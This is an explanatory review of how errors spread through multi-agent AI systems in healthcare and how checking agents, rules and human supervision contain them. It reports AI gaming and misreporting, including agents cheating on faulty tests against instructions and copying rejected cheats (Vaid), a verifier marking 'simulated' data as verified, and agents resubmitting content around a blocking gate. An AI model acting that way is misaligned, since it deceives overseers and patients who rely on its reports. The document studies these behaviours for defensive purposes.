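A later agent can repair an error as well as repeat it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three language models on ten topics, including vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written, then produced its own version. The researchers split each answer into separate factual claims and scored them using reference facts and a language model's judgement. An answer's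 hallucination score, *h*, runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that more of its content is false or unsupported.

They measured propagation in three ways, where *i* is a model's position and *L* is the last position:

- Relative change at one step: ρᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) ÷ hᵢ₋₁
- Total change over the chain: Γ = h_L − h₁
- Amplification factor: A = h_L ÷ h₁

In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so Γ = −0.150 and A = 0.64. An A below 1 means the chain reduced hallucination overall. In chains of two models, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, with A = 0.84.

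This is better than simple arithmetic predicts, because the arithmetic leaves out repairs. But factual accuracy in the three-model chains also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one model to the next and found that 54.6% of the changes corrected or weakened a false claim, 7.3% made one worse, and 15.2% deleted a claim or damaged a true one. An agent can therefore lower its hallucination score by leaving claims out. Omitting a true statement about an allergy from a patient's record could do more harm than keeping a doubtful one about diet.

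The improvement may also come from switching to a model that scores better on this measure. Based on the published averages, GPT-5.3 appears to have always gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama's overall average is 0.272, exactly the score at the third position. The main comparison therefore cannot separate that effect from the benefit of another round of revision.

Jamshidi and colleagues also describe the chain with an equation. Ignoring random variation, each agent keeps a fraction α of the previous score, and uncertainty in the original prompt adds a fixed amount δ:

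hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + δ

If α is between 0 and 1, the score settles at δ ÷ (1 − α). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it settles at 0.2 as more agents join the chain. If the doctor's request says only "Morgan", adding agents will not resolve the ambiguity, because each new agent faces it too.

### Predicting which systems are fragile

Testing every possible error in a complete system takes a lot of resources. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to use measurements of individual agents to predict how the whole system would respond to an error. They ran the same question twice under matched conditions, once as normal and once with a planted error. A language model then scored how much each agent's input and output had changed between the two runs.

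From these scores they fitted two sets of weights for each agent. The weights in A describe how changes in the source and in earlier agents' messages alter the agent's input, and those in M describe how the agent's output responds:

change in input = A × changes arriving from the source and earlier agents

change in output = M × change in input

Their method, called REPA, applies these weights in the order in which the agents run and adds the effects where paths meet. Suppose a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that agent passes on 80% of the change and the next passes on half of what it receives, the final answer should change by 0.2. The full method does this for four kinds of error at once, including factual errors and invented content, and allows one kind to turn into another.

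Yu and colleagues tested six arrangements of agents with three Qwen models. REPA's ranking of how strongly each system would respond to a planted error had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A formula fitted directly from the planted error to the final answer had a correlation of 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the direct formula at predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Developers could use such a method to decide which design to test hardest, but not to estimate a patient's risk, because the scores measure the response to planted errors rather than the probability that a task fails.

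In the same study, the researchers planted a factual error in the material that all the agents received, and average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they planted it in one agent's input, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The systems tested included some that used voting and debate, which give agents a chance to correct one another.

The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its multi-agent systems still lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the shared input was wrong. The size of the loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the same underlying model, accuracy fell from 34% to 28% in a feedback loop and from 38% to 8% in a mesh.

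An error in the shared input reaches more agents, so the system as a whole receives more false information. The experiment's comparison therefore does not separate this effect from the loss of independence, although a corrupted patient record would cause both.

### Five hops from origin to symptom

Wang and colleagues traced errors back through 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They used the language model Claude to read each run's full trajectory and record where the error entered, each later step that reused it, and any evidence against it.

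Errors passed through a median of five hops between their origin and the visible symptom, with a range of two to eight. They tended to enter early. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. Invented facts led to failure after a median of five steps, and misread observations after 8.5. This difference is tentative because the error originated in a misread observation in only ten runs. Reading the wrong potassium result is an error of this kind.

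In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents could have stopped before the failure because something in the trajectory contradicted the error, as Anna's result of 4.8 would have done. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

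Detecting a problem did not fix it either. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and there was some kind of response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the assumption that had caused the error. A potassium agent would do the same if it recalculated the dose after a warning but still used 2.9.

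These findings depend on one AI annotator, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. They did compare its results with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in each run, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents notice contradictory evidence and recover.

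### Going back to the source

The most direct way to contain an error is for each important step to reread the original data. A deterministic core that fetches the potassium result itself already does this, as long as it searches by Anna's hospital number. Wang and colleagues judged that checking beliefs against the outside world in this way would have addressed the error in 43% of the failed runs, and that fixing the terms of the task at the start would have addressed it in 67%. For the potassium agent, fixing the terms means putting Anna's hospital number in the request instead of a surname. Wang and colleagues based these judgements on reading the trajectories and did not rerun the agents with the controls in place.

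Other experiments offer some support. In the study by Jamshidi and colleagues, a single model that consulted retrieved documents had a factual accuracy of 0.798, compared with 0.769 at the end of the three-model chain, but the single model also had a higher hallucination score. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent in each system to receive retrieved evidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, with 16% more text processed. Giving the evidence to every agent took considerably more processing and was not always more accurate. They planted no errors in this test, so it shows that evidence improves answers in general, but not that it repairs a corrupted chain.

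Rereading the source does not catch an error in the source itself. For example, a laboratory may record a falsely high potassium level because blood cells burst in the sample tube and released potassium. Every program that looks up the result will get the same false number, and only a new blood sample can correct it. The affected glucose sensors posed the same problem, which is why their users needed a separate meter.

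### Checking what crosses the boundary

Agents often pass information to one another as ordinary sentences, so a unit or a name can go missing without anyone noticing. A *typed interface* accepts only specified fields, each in a set format. For a potassium result, these might be the hospital number, the value, the unit and the time of the sample. If the hospital number on the result does not match the one on the order, the software can reject the result before any model interprets it.

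The interface can also test whether a value is plausible. A range limit would stop a potassium of 29, perhaps from a missing decimal point, but would accept Alan's 2.9. A comparison with Anna's previous result would show a drop from 4.8 to 2.9 in one day. Such a drop can be real, so the software should hold the order and ask for confirmation instead of discarding the result. A false glucose reading within the normal range of variation could pass both tests.

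The interface also needs a clear way to report that no result exists. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The existing labels attributed 21 of these failures to an agent other than the coordinator. If a hospital program filled in a missing laboratory value with a default, the default could be mistaken for a measurement, and investigators might then blame the wrong component for the error.

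### Recording where each fact came from

*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. The note in Anna's chart should include a link to the laboratory result, the hospital number on that result, and a label showing that an agent wrote the note. The discharge agent could then follow the link, see that the hospital number is Alan's, and stop.

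Wang and colleagues judged provenance the most direct remedy for 20 of the 95 failures, more than any other control. Most of these 20 began with an invented fact, which a system could have refused to store without a source. Provenance can also prevent false confirmation. If the order, the note and the discharge summary all point to the same laboratory result, software can count them as one piece of evidence.

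Provenance also helps after someone discovers the mistake. The hospital can search for every note, order and summary that used the misassigned result, much as Abbott's customers could enter a serial number to check whether their sensor was affected. But provenance only identifies the source of a value, so a false reading from a faulty sensor can still have a complete and accurate provenance record.

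### Reversing an action

Software engineers often recover from a failure by restoring an earlier saved state of the program. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its changes to the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting its memory would not have changed the account name back. Similarly, resetting the potassium agent would leave Anna's order active and the false note in her chart.

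A hospital therefore needs a *transaction*, a group of linked changes that the software completes or cancels together. The software can hold the order and the note as drafts until the identity and dose checks pass, then make both final. If a check fails, it discards both.

Ordinary software can give each request a unique key, so that if the request is sent again, the receiving system recognises the repeat and ignores it. But a language model may write the request differently the second time. It might order 40 mmol of potassium and then 40 mEq, which is the same amount in another unit. If the key is based on the wording, the two requests will have different keys, and the receiving system will treat them as two orders. The software should base the key on the doctor's original request instead.

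Reversing a final order requires new actions to counter the old ones. The hospital has to cancel any remaining doses, tell the nurse, and mark the note as wrong while keeping the original for investigators. It also has to alert every program that has read the note, including the discharge agent. If Anna has already received the potassium, she needs a blood test and perhaps heart monitoring, and Alan still needs treatment for his low potassium.

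## AI agents that check other AI agents

A second agent that looked up Anna Morgan's own potassium result could have stopped the wrong order. Developers set up agents to catch each other's mistakes in two main ways. In a *panel*, several agents discuss a case and settle on an answer, as specialists do in a hospital meeting. In a *review*, one agent checks what another has done or plans to do, then approves it or objects.

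Adding agents, whether as panel members or reviewers, does not by itself make a system safer. The added agents need separate evidence and different weaknesses to avoid a common-cause failure, and they must be able to stop an action they object to. A dissenting agent on a panel needs a way to hold the decision or bring in a clinician, and a reviewer needs to see an order before the hospital's system accepts it.

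### Panels of medical agents

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested six designs for panels of AI agents, using a method called MedAgentAudit. In a typical design, agents with labels such as "radiologist" or "surgeon" analyse the case separately. Another agent combines their views, the specialist agents review the result, and the cycle repeats until they agree or reach the round limit.

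The questions came from six datasets. Three contained text, such as US medical licensing questions, and three contained pathology or radiology images. Each of the six panels answered 100 questions from each dataset with each of four language models, for a total of 14,400 cases.

A language model labeled problems in 720 discussion logs, and two clinical experts consolidated the labels into ten types of failure. An auditor running on Gemini 3 Flash then checked all 14,400 cases for these failures without influencing the discussions.

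| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Stating a fact or image finding that the case does not support | 16.6% |
| | Answering without using the image or other required input | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Repeating first views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| | Giving generic reasoning in a specialist role | 42.7% |
| | Lacking the specialty that the case needs | 22.7% (only designs that choose roles for each case) |
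| | Leaving contradictory claims unresolved | 9.3% |
| Decision | Deferring to an agent's role or style instead of checking the evidence | 28.8% |
| | Changing position between rounds without new information | 18.5% (only cases that allow a comparison between rounds) |
| | Overlooking contradictions in the reasons for an agreed answer | 5.5% |
| | Suppressing a correct minority view | 5.1% |

Discussion did not reliably improve the answers. In 144 comparisons based on the published scores, a panel scored higher than a single copy of the same model in 57, lower in 70 and the same in 17. Many differences were only one or two questions out of 100, but some were larger. GPT-5.2 alone answered 77% of questions about research abstracts correctly, while panels running on it scored between 67% and 72%.

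The 98.4% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every case in which the failure happened at least once, and repeating a correct first view does no harm. But it does mean that a later agent's agreement adds little evidence. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that mistake, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer.

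The 5.1% figure for suppressed minority opinions probably understates the problem. This failure can occur only when an agent in the minority is right, so the rate among those cases must be higher. In one brain scan, a radiology agent correctly identified the fluid-filled ventricles as enlarged, but the panel kept the majority view that they were normal.

Deference to authority became more common as discussions went on. The auditor found it in 35.3% of summaries in the first round, 63.2% in the second and 68.8% in the third. In the second round of one discussion, two specialists gave the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the summarising agent chose a different answer because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology". Part of the rise may be because several designs stop as soon as the agents agree, so the later rounds contain a larger share of disputed cases.

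The auditor also made mistakes. Medical experts reviewed 200 of its flags and confirmed 152. They also reviewed 200 cases it had passed and found a failure in six. For deference to authority, they confirmed 13 of 20 flags and found no missed cases. If those proportions held across the study, the true rate of this failure would be about 19% instead of 28.8%. The experts agreed only moderately with one another about this failure, so the 19% is also rough.

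False agreement matters because it may influence clinicians' decisions. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a narrative review by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists agreement among agents as one reason clinicians may defer to AI instead of using their own judgement.

### Why ten judges are worth fewer than ten

Every agent in a MedAgentAudit panel ran on the same model, so the specialists had different instructions but probably shared most of their weaknesses. A hospital could mix models from different companies, but research on AI judges suggests that this helps less than expected.

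Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. The ten judges provided roughly as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result, where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation:

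effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ, or about 4.8, so even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones if the correlation stayed the same.

Better models do not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another type of automated judge, and finds that the two tend to err in the same places.

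*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. This happened because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it gives the same wrong answer itself.

### Planting errors to test a reviewer

Researchers can test an AI reviewer by planting an error and checking whether the reviewer flags it. Ghafouri (2026) did this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, using MedAgentBench, a virtual record system with de-identified patient data. Ghafouri took 193 correct trajectories, 137 from agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error. Six AI judges, all publicly downloadable models, reviewed the correct and faulty versions separately.

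The share of errors that a judge detects is a misleading measure, because a judge that calls everything unsafe will detect them all. Ghafouri instead used *paired discrimination*, which compares the judge's verdicts on the two versions of each trajectory:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) ÷ n

Here *n* is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty version, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct one. The result equals the share of faulty versions flagged minus the share of correct versions flagged.

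Suppose a judge reviews 100 pairs. It flags both versions in 50 pairs, only the faulty version in 30, only the correct version in 10, and neither in 10. It has detected 80% of the errors but also flagged 60% of the correct trajectories. Its Δ is (30 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.20. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0.

The judges' performance depended heavily on how much they could see. These results are averages for the six judges when the instructions told them to examine each step:

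| What the judge saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed the final answer | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The tool calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record system's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that sees only an agent's answer cannot detect a skipped laboratory check if the answer stays the same. These judges also missed errors that did change the answer, presumably because a wrong potassium value looks as plausible as the right one without the record.

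Judges that saw the tool calls but not the responses caught all 12 of the most dangerous errors, the highest detection rate for those errors in the table. But they also flagged 39% of the correct trajectories, so a hospital using them would have to investigate many sound orders.

Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve overall performance, and it reduced Δ for misreported clinical values by 0.18. A convincing explanation may make a wrong number easier to accept. The record system's responses are far more useful to a reviewer of clinical actions than the agent's account of them.

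### What the judges missed

Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker, ordinary software that tests each trajectory against fixed requirements. For example, it verifies the patient's identity and checks that the agent looked up the laboratory result before placing an order. The checker and the judges, which now saw the full trajectory, detected different errors:

| Planted error | Number | Detected by the rule-based checker | Detected by a majority of the six judges |
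|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order placed or omitted against the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
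| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The judges did worst on misreported values, even when they were given the true value. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that had passed a trajectory as safe. In nine, the judge's explanation noted that the reported value contradicted the record, but the judge did not treat this as a reason to object. A fixed rule that compares the two numbers would avoid this problem, as long as it could find both.

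By the study's rules, 12 of the planted errors could have caused death or permanent harm, or required treatment to keep the patient alive. Nine of these were tenfold overdoses. Five of the six judges caught all 12 errors, but MedGemma 27B missed four of the overdoses.

MedGemma is the medically trained version of Gemma 3 27B, a general model that missed none of the twelve errors. MedGemma's overall Δ was also lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.81 for Gemma. Twelve errors are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely, and no clinician reviewed the severity ratings. Still, a developer should not assume that medical training makes a model a better reviewer.

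Combining the six judges raised Δ only from 0.81, the best individual score, to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. Combining a majority of the judges with the rule-based checker helped much more. Together they caught 97% of the planted errors, compared with 87% for the judges alone and 71% for the checker alone. The rules found skipped steps that some judges missed, and the judges detected wrong drug codes that the rules did not cover.

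### The cost of false alarms

Ghafouri does not give a false-alarm rate for the combination that reached 97%. Individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of correct trajectories. The rule-based checker could not raise a false alarm in this test, because Ghafouri kept only the correct trajectories that had passed it. In a hospital, it would sometimes flag sound care that the writers of its rules had not anticipated.

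Even a low false-alarm rate is a burden when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1% of trajectories contained an error, compared with 63% if 5% did. At the 1% rate, 1,000 trajectories would produce eight or nine real warnings and about 26 false ones. A reviewer that works well on an unreliable agent may therefore give mostly false warnings once developers improve the agent.

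The study tested single planted errors in short tasks, and 32 of the 34 correct trajectories with medication orders were scripted. Agents' natural mistakes may be harder to recognise. The rule-based checker did flag natural mistakes in nine of the 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In these nine runs, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result that justified this decision. The grader also accepted all 38 planted cases of a skipped laboratory check.

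### A reviewer with the power to block

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a checking agent was part of a pre-execution gate and could stop an entry before it reached the record, whereas the judges in Ghafouri's study graded finished trajectories. The researchers, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, had six agents write radiology documents for synthetic patients, such as notes recording whether anyone had told the referring doctor about an urgent finding. The checking agent ran on Gemma-4-31B and could read every document available to the agent under review.

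The researchers counted runs in which the agent made at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body.

| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and a checking agent | 13.2% |

The checking agent prevented high-severity errors in about 3.5% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.3%). The effect of the rules alone was less certain, and its interval included zero. Both estimates are averages across six agents, because the study was too small to show a clear effect for any one of them.

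The rules and the checking agent blocked entries 595 times, but only 191 of these blocks (32%) were justified. In the simulation, an agent could revise a blocked entry twice, and the unjustified blocks did not measurably reduce the share of tasks it completed correctly. On a ward, such blocks could delay an urgent message or interrupt a radiologist.

A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block. Sometimes the agent removed the claim the gate had rejected and resubmitted the misleading content around it.

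Many of the remaining errors came from plausible but false statements that the researchers had planted in outside documents. In one scenario, a transfer letter gave the wrong side for a patient's collapsed lung. Even with all the safeguards, 17.4% of the runs with misleading documents ended in a high-severity error. For two of the agents, Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checking agent's model with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, but this did not reduce errors further. A single set of runs cannot rule out a modest benefit, but the result suggests that a stronger model is a poor substitute for better evidence or for a fixed rule that the department's own report takes priority over an outside letter until someone resolves the conflict.

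### When each agent leaves safety to another

Checking can also fail because no agent treats the overall result as its responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this with software and consulting tasks in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They tested it on synthetic records, so this is evidence about teamwork and not about treating patients.

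The task required the program to meet a safety goal, detecting at least 95% of sepsis cases, and a cost goal, keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Detecting 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, so the average cost would be at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to give up.

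One study had AI agents write a program to detect sepsis. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 for the other two models. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other.

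Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. An AI model's review of the transcripts found that it was less common in teams for any agent to test the finished program, notice that it was missing sepsis cases, or try to fix it.

Across all five models, single agents had a detection rate 24 percentage points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The researchers had not assigned the behaviours at random, so this result supports the explanation but does not prove it. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

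Ordinary reviews did not reliably help. In some teams, a coding agent could not finish its part until a reviewer approved it, and some reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably help either. Two measures worked better in combination: a *safety lead*, which was a coding agent responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any part of it, and a written safety specification that the manager gave to every agent.

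| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis detection over the ordinary team, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 |
| Single agent | 24.1 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 |

In the recommender task, the combination closed about two thirds of the gap, while a safety lead alone made almost no difference. All the agents ran on Claude models.

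Clinical agents could easily follow the same pattern. One agent might check the potassium dose and another the format of the order, while neither checks whether the patient should receive potassium at all. Such a team needs one agent, or preferably a person, who is responsible for the whole order and has the authority to hold it.

### Bad examples that survive rejection

Even when a reviewer correctly rejects an action, other agents may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. An agent could accept the failure, report the test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

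Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' work. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Labeling the cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected. Even so, 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated. One likely reason is that they had seen a method that passed the test, when no honest solution could pass it.

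Warnings from honest agents helped most when they arrived early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied a cheat marked as accepted in the record.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, and the results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were also unusual because no honest solution could pass. The closest clinical equivalent may be a form that rejects a truthful entry. If one agent gets past the form by entering an invented patient weight, others could learn from the log to do the same.

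A hospital should therefore keep rejected actions for its investigators but hide them from working agents. This precaution is reasonable but unproven, since Vaid only proposes testing whether removing rejected work from the shared record stops the copying. The hospital should also fix the form.

### When a checking agent is worth having

A hospital can estimate whether a checking agent is worth adding to its other safeguards. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions with an error that those safeguards miss, *s* the share of these errors that the checking agent stops, and *f* the share of correct actions that it blocks. *H* is the average harm from an error, *c* the cost of an unnecessary block and *k* the cost of running the check, all in the same unit. The checking agent is worth having if:

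p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × c + k

Suppose three in every 1,000 potassium orders contain an error that the fixed rules miss. A checking agent that stops 80% of these errors and blocks 3% of correct orders would, per 1,000 orders, stop 2.4 errors and hold up about 30 correct orders, or roughly 12 for each error stopped. That may be worthwhile for potassium, since one of those errors could stop a patient's heart, although a delay can also harm someone whose potassium is dangerously low. The same ratio would not be worthwhile for checking the wording of appointment reminders.

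Fixed rules should come first because they need less computing power. For the potassium agent, they already cover the patient's identity, the laboratory result and the dose. A checking agent is more useful for tasks that nobody can write a complete rule for, such as noticing that a possible diagnosis has become a definite one in a note, or that a doctor has advised against potassium in a free-text comment.

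The checking agent should fetch the patient's record itself, using the hospital number from the doctor's original request. It should compare the record with the proposed order before seeing the first agent's explanation. It should preferably run on a different model, although the hospital should not count it as fully independent. It needs authority to hold the whole order, and the first agent should not be able to overrule it. If the two agents still disagree after one revision, both versions and the source data should go to a pharmacist or doctor, because further discussion between the agents could produce agreement without new evidence.

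Before relying on the checking agent, the hospital should measure *s* and *f* with pairs of correct and faulty orders from its own workflow, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. The faulty orders should include misreported values and plausible but wrong outside documents, because a test with only tenfold overdoses would overstate how well most reviewers perform.

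## Human supervision, intervention and handover

When a checking agent and an ordering agent cannot agree, the order goes to a pharmacist or doctor, who may have only a minute between patients to review it. That person can prevent harm only if the order arrives early enough and with enough information to resolve the disagreement.

### Before, during or after the action

A hospital can ask people to approve each of the agent's actions, to watch the agent and step in, or to review its work later. People need different information and have different amounts of time to act under each arrangement.

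| Arrangement | What the person must see | Time available | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The proposed order, the patient's identity and the source data | As long as treatment can safely wait | Any faulty order they recognise |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | What the agent has done, is doing and will do next | From the first warning until the effect is irreversible | The rest of a series of orders or of a slow infusion |
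| Review afterwards | The full trajectory and what happened to the patient | Usually days or weeks | Repeats of the error, and harm that develops slowly |

Approval covers only what the agent proposes. If the potassium agent misses a low result, no order appears in the queue for the doctor to review. To find such omissions, someone has to review a sample of patients as well as a sample of orders.

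An approver may also see very little of the work behind an order. Kantor (2026) points out in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* that an agent's output can depend on dozens or even thousands of model outputs that the user never reads. Supervising an agent therefore means overseeing a workflow, which is harder than checking an answer.

How much harm monitoring can prevent depends on the delay between the agent's error and the human's intervention. For example, an agent might wrongly start an infusion of 20 mmol of potassium over two hours. An alarm sounds after 20 minutes, the doctor opens it 25 minutes later, and checking the chart and stopping the pump takes another 5 minutes. By then the patient has received about 8 mmol. If the agent had ordered a single drink of potassium solution instead, the patient would probably have swallowed all of it before the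 doctor saw the alarm.

### Physicians given wrong advice

People who check a machine's output tend to accept it too readily, which is known as *automation bias*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomised trial to measure it in physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, and DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 44 participants. All had trained to use language models, with hands-on practice in writing prompts and judging the answers.

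Each physician worked through six diagnostic cases. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the suggestions, and could change or reject them.

According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians who received some wrong advice had an average diagnostic accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their accuracy in naming the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 percentage points lower. The newsletter reports a 14-point gap in overall accuracy, but the averages differ by 11.6 points, so the larger figure probably includes a statistical adjustment.

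The averages also suggest that human supervision offers some protection against wrong advice. Both groups had sound advice in three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three, where the misled physicians would have averaged about 62%. The wrong advice clearly hurt their performance, but they must have resisted much of it. An agent that acted on the same advice without human review would not have had this protection.

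The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether using the model helps or harms physicians overall. Errors also appeared in half the cases, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors would mislead fewer physicians, but each might be harder to catch, because people who have seen a long run of good advice have less reason to look closely.

Experience seems to help clinicians catch AI errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Kantor worries that such experience will become scarcer, because today's clinicians trained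 before AI was widespread and their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do themselves.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in a second randomised trial, with a planned enrolment of 50 according to Clinical Trials Finder. Physicians again saw six cases, half of them with seriously flawed advice. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, one group first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, then saw each recommendation with a colour showing confidence, such as red for low. The control group saw the recommendations alone.

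This remedy depends on the colours being accurate. If the model is confident and wrong, a reassuring colour will appear beside the bad advice and may discourage the physician from checking it. Researchers also need to count how often physicians reject good advice because of a red label, since a warning is of little use if it makes physicians distrust all advice.

Six cases cannot show how months of uneventful use affect a supervisor's attention, and the evidence on that comes mostly from outside medicine. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On the driver's final trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. One fatal crash cannot establish a general rate, but it suggests that repeated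 warnings may not restore a supervisor's attention.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying supervision that starts strict and loosens in stages. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there of an app that diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes treatment. The patient fills in a medical history and scans their face from five angles. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

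Utah has agreed not to enforce certain licensing and pharmacy rules against Nolla for this one service, but it has not licensed the software as a prescriber. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that this relief covers only state administrative enforcement, so federal law still applies and the company can still face lawsuits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the agreement is not a state endorsement and does not affect the FDA's authority over medical devices. If the FDA considers the app a device, Utah's permission cannot replace FDA clearance.

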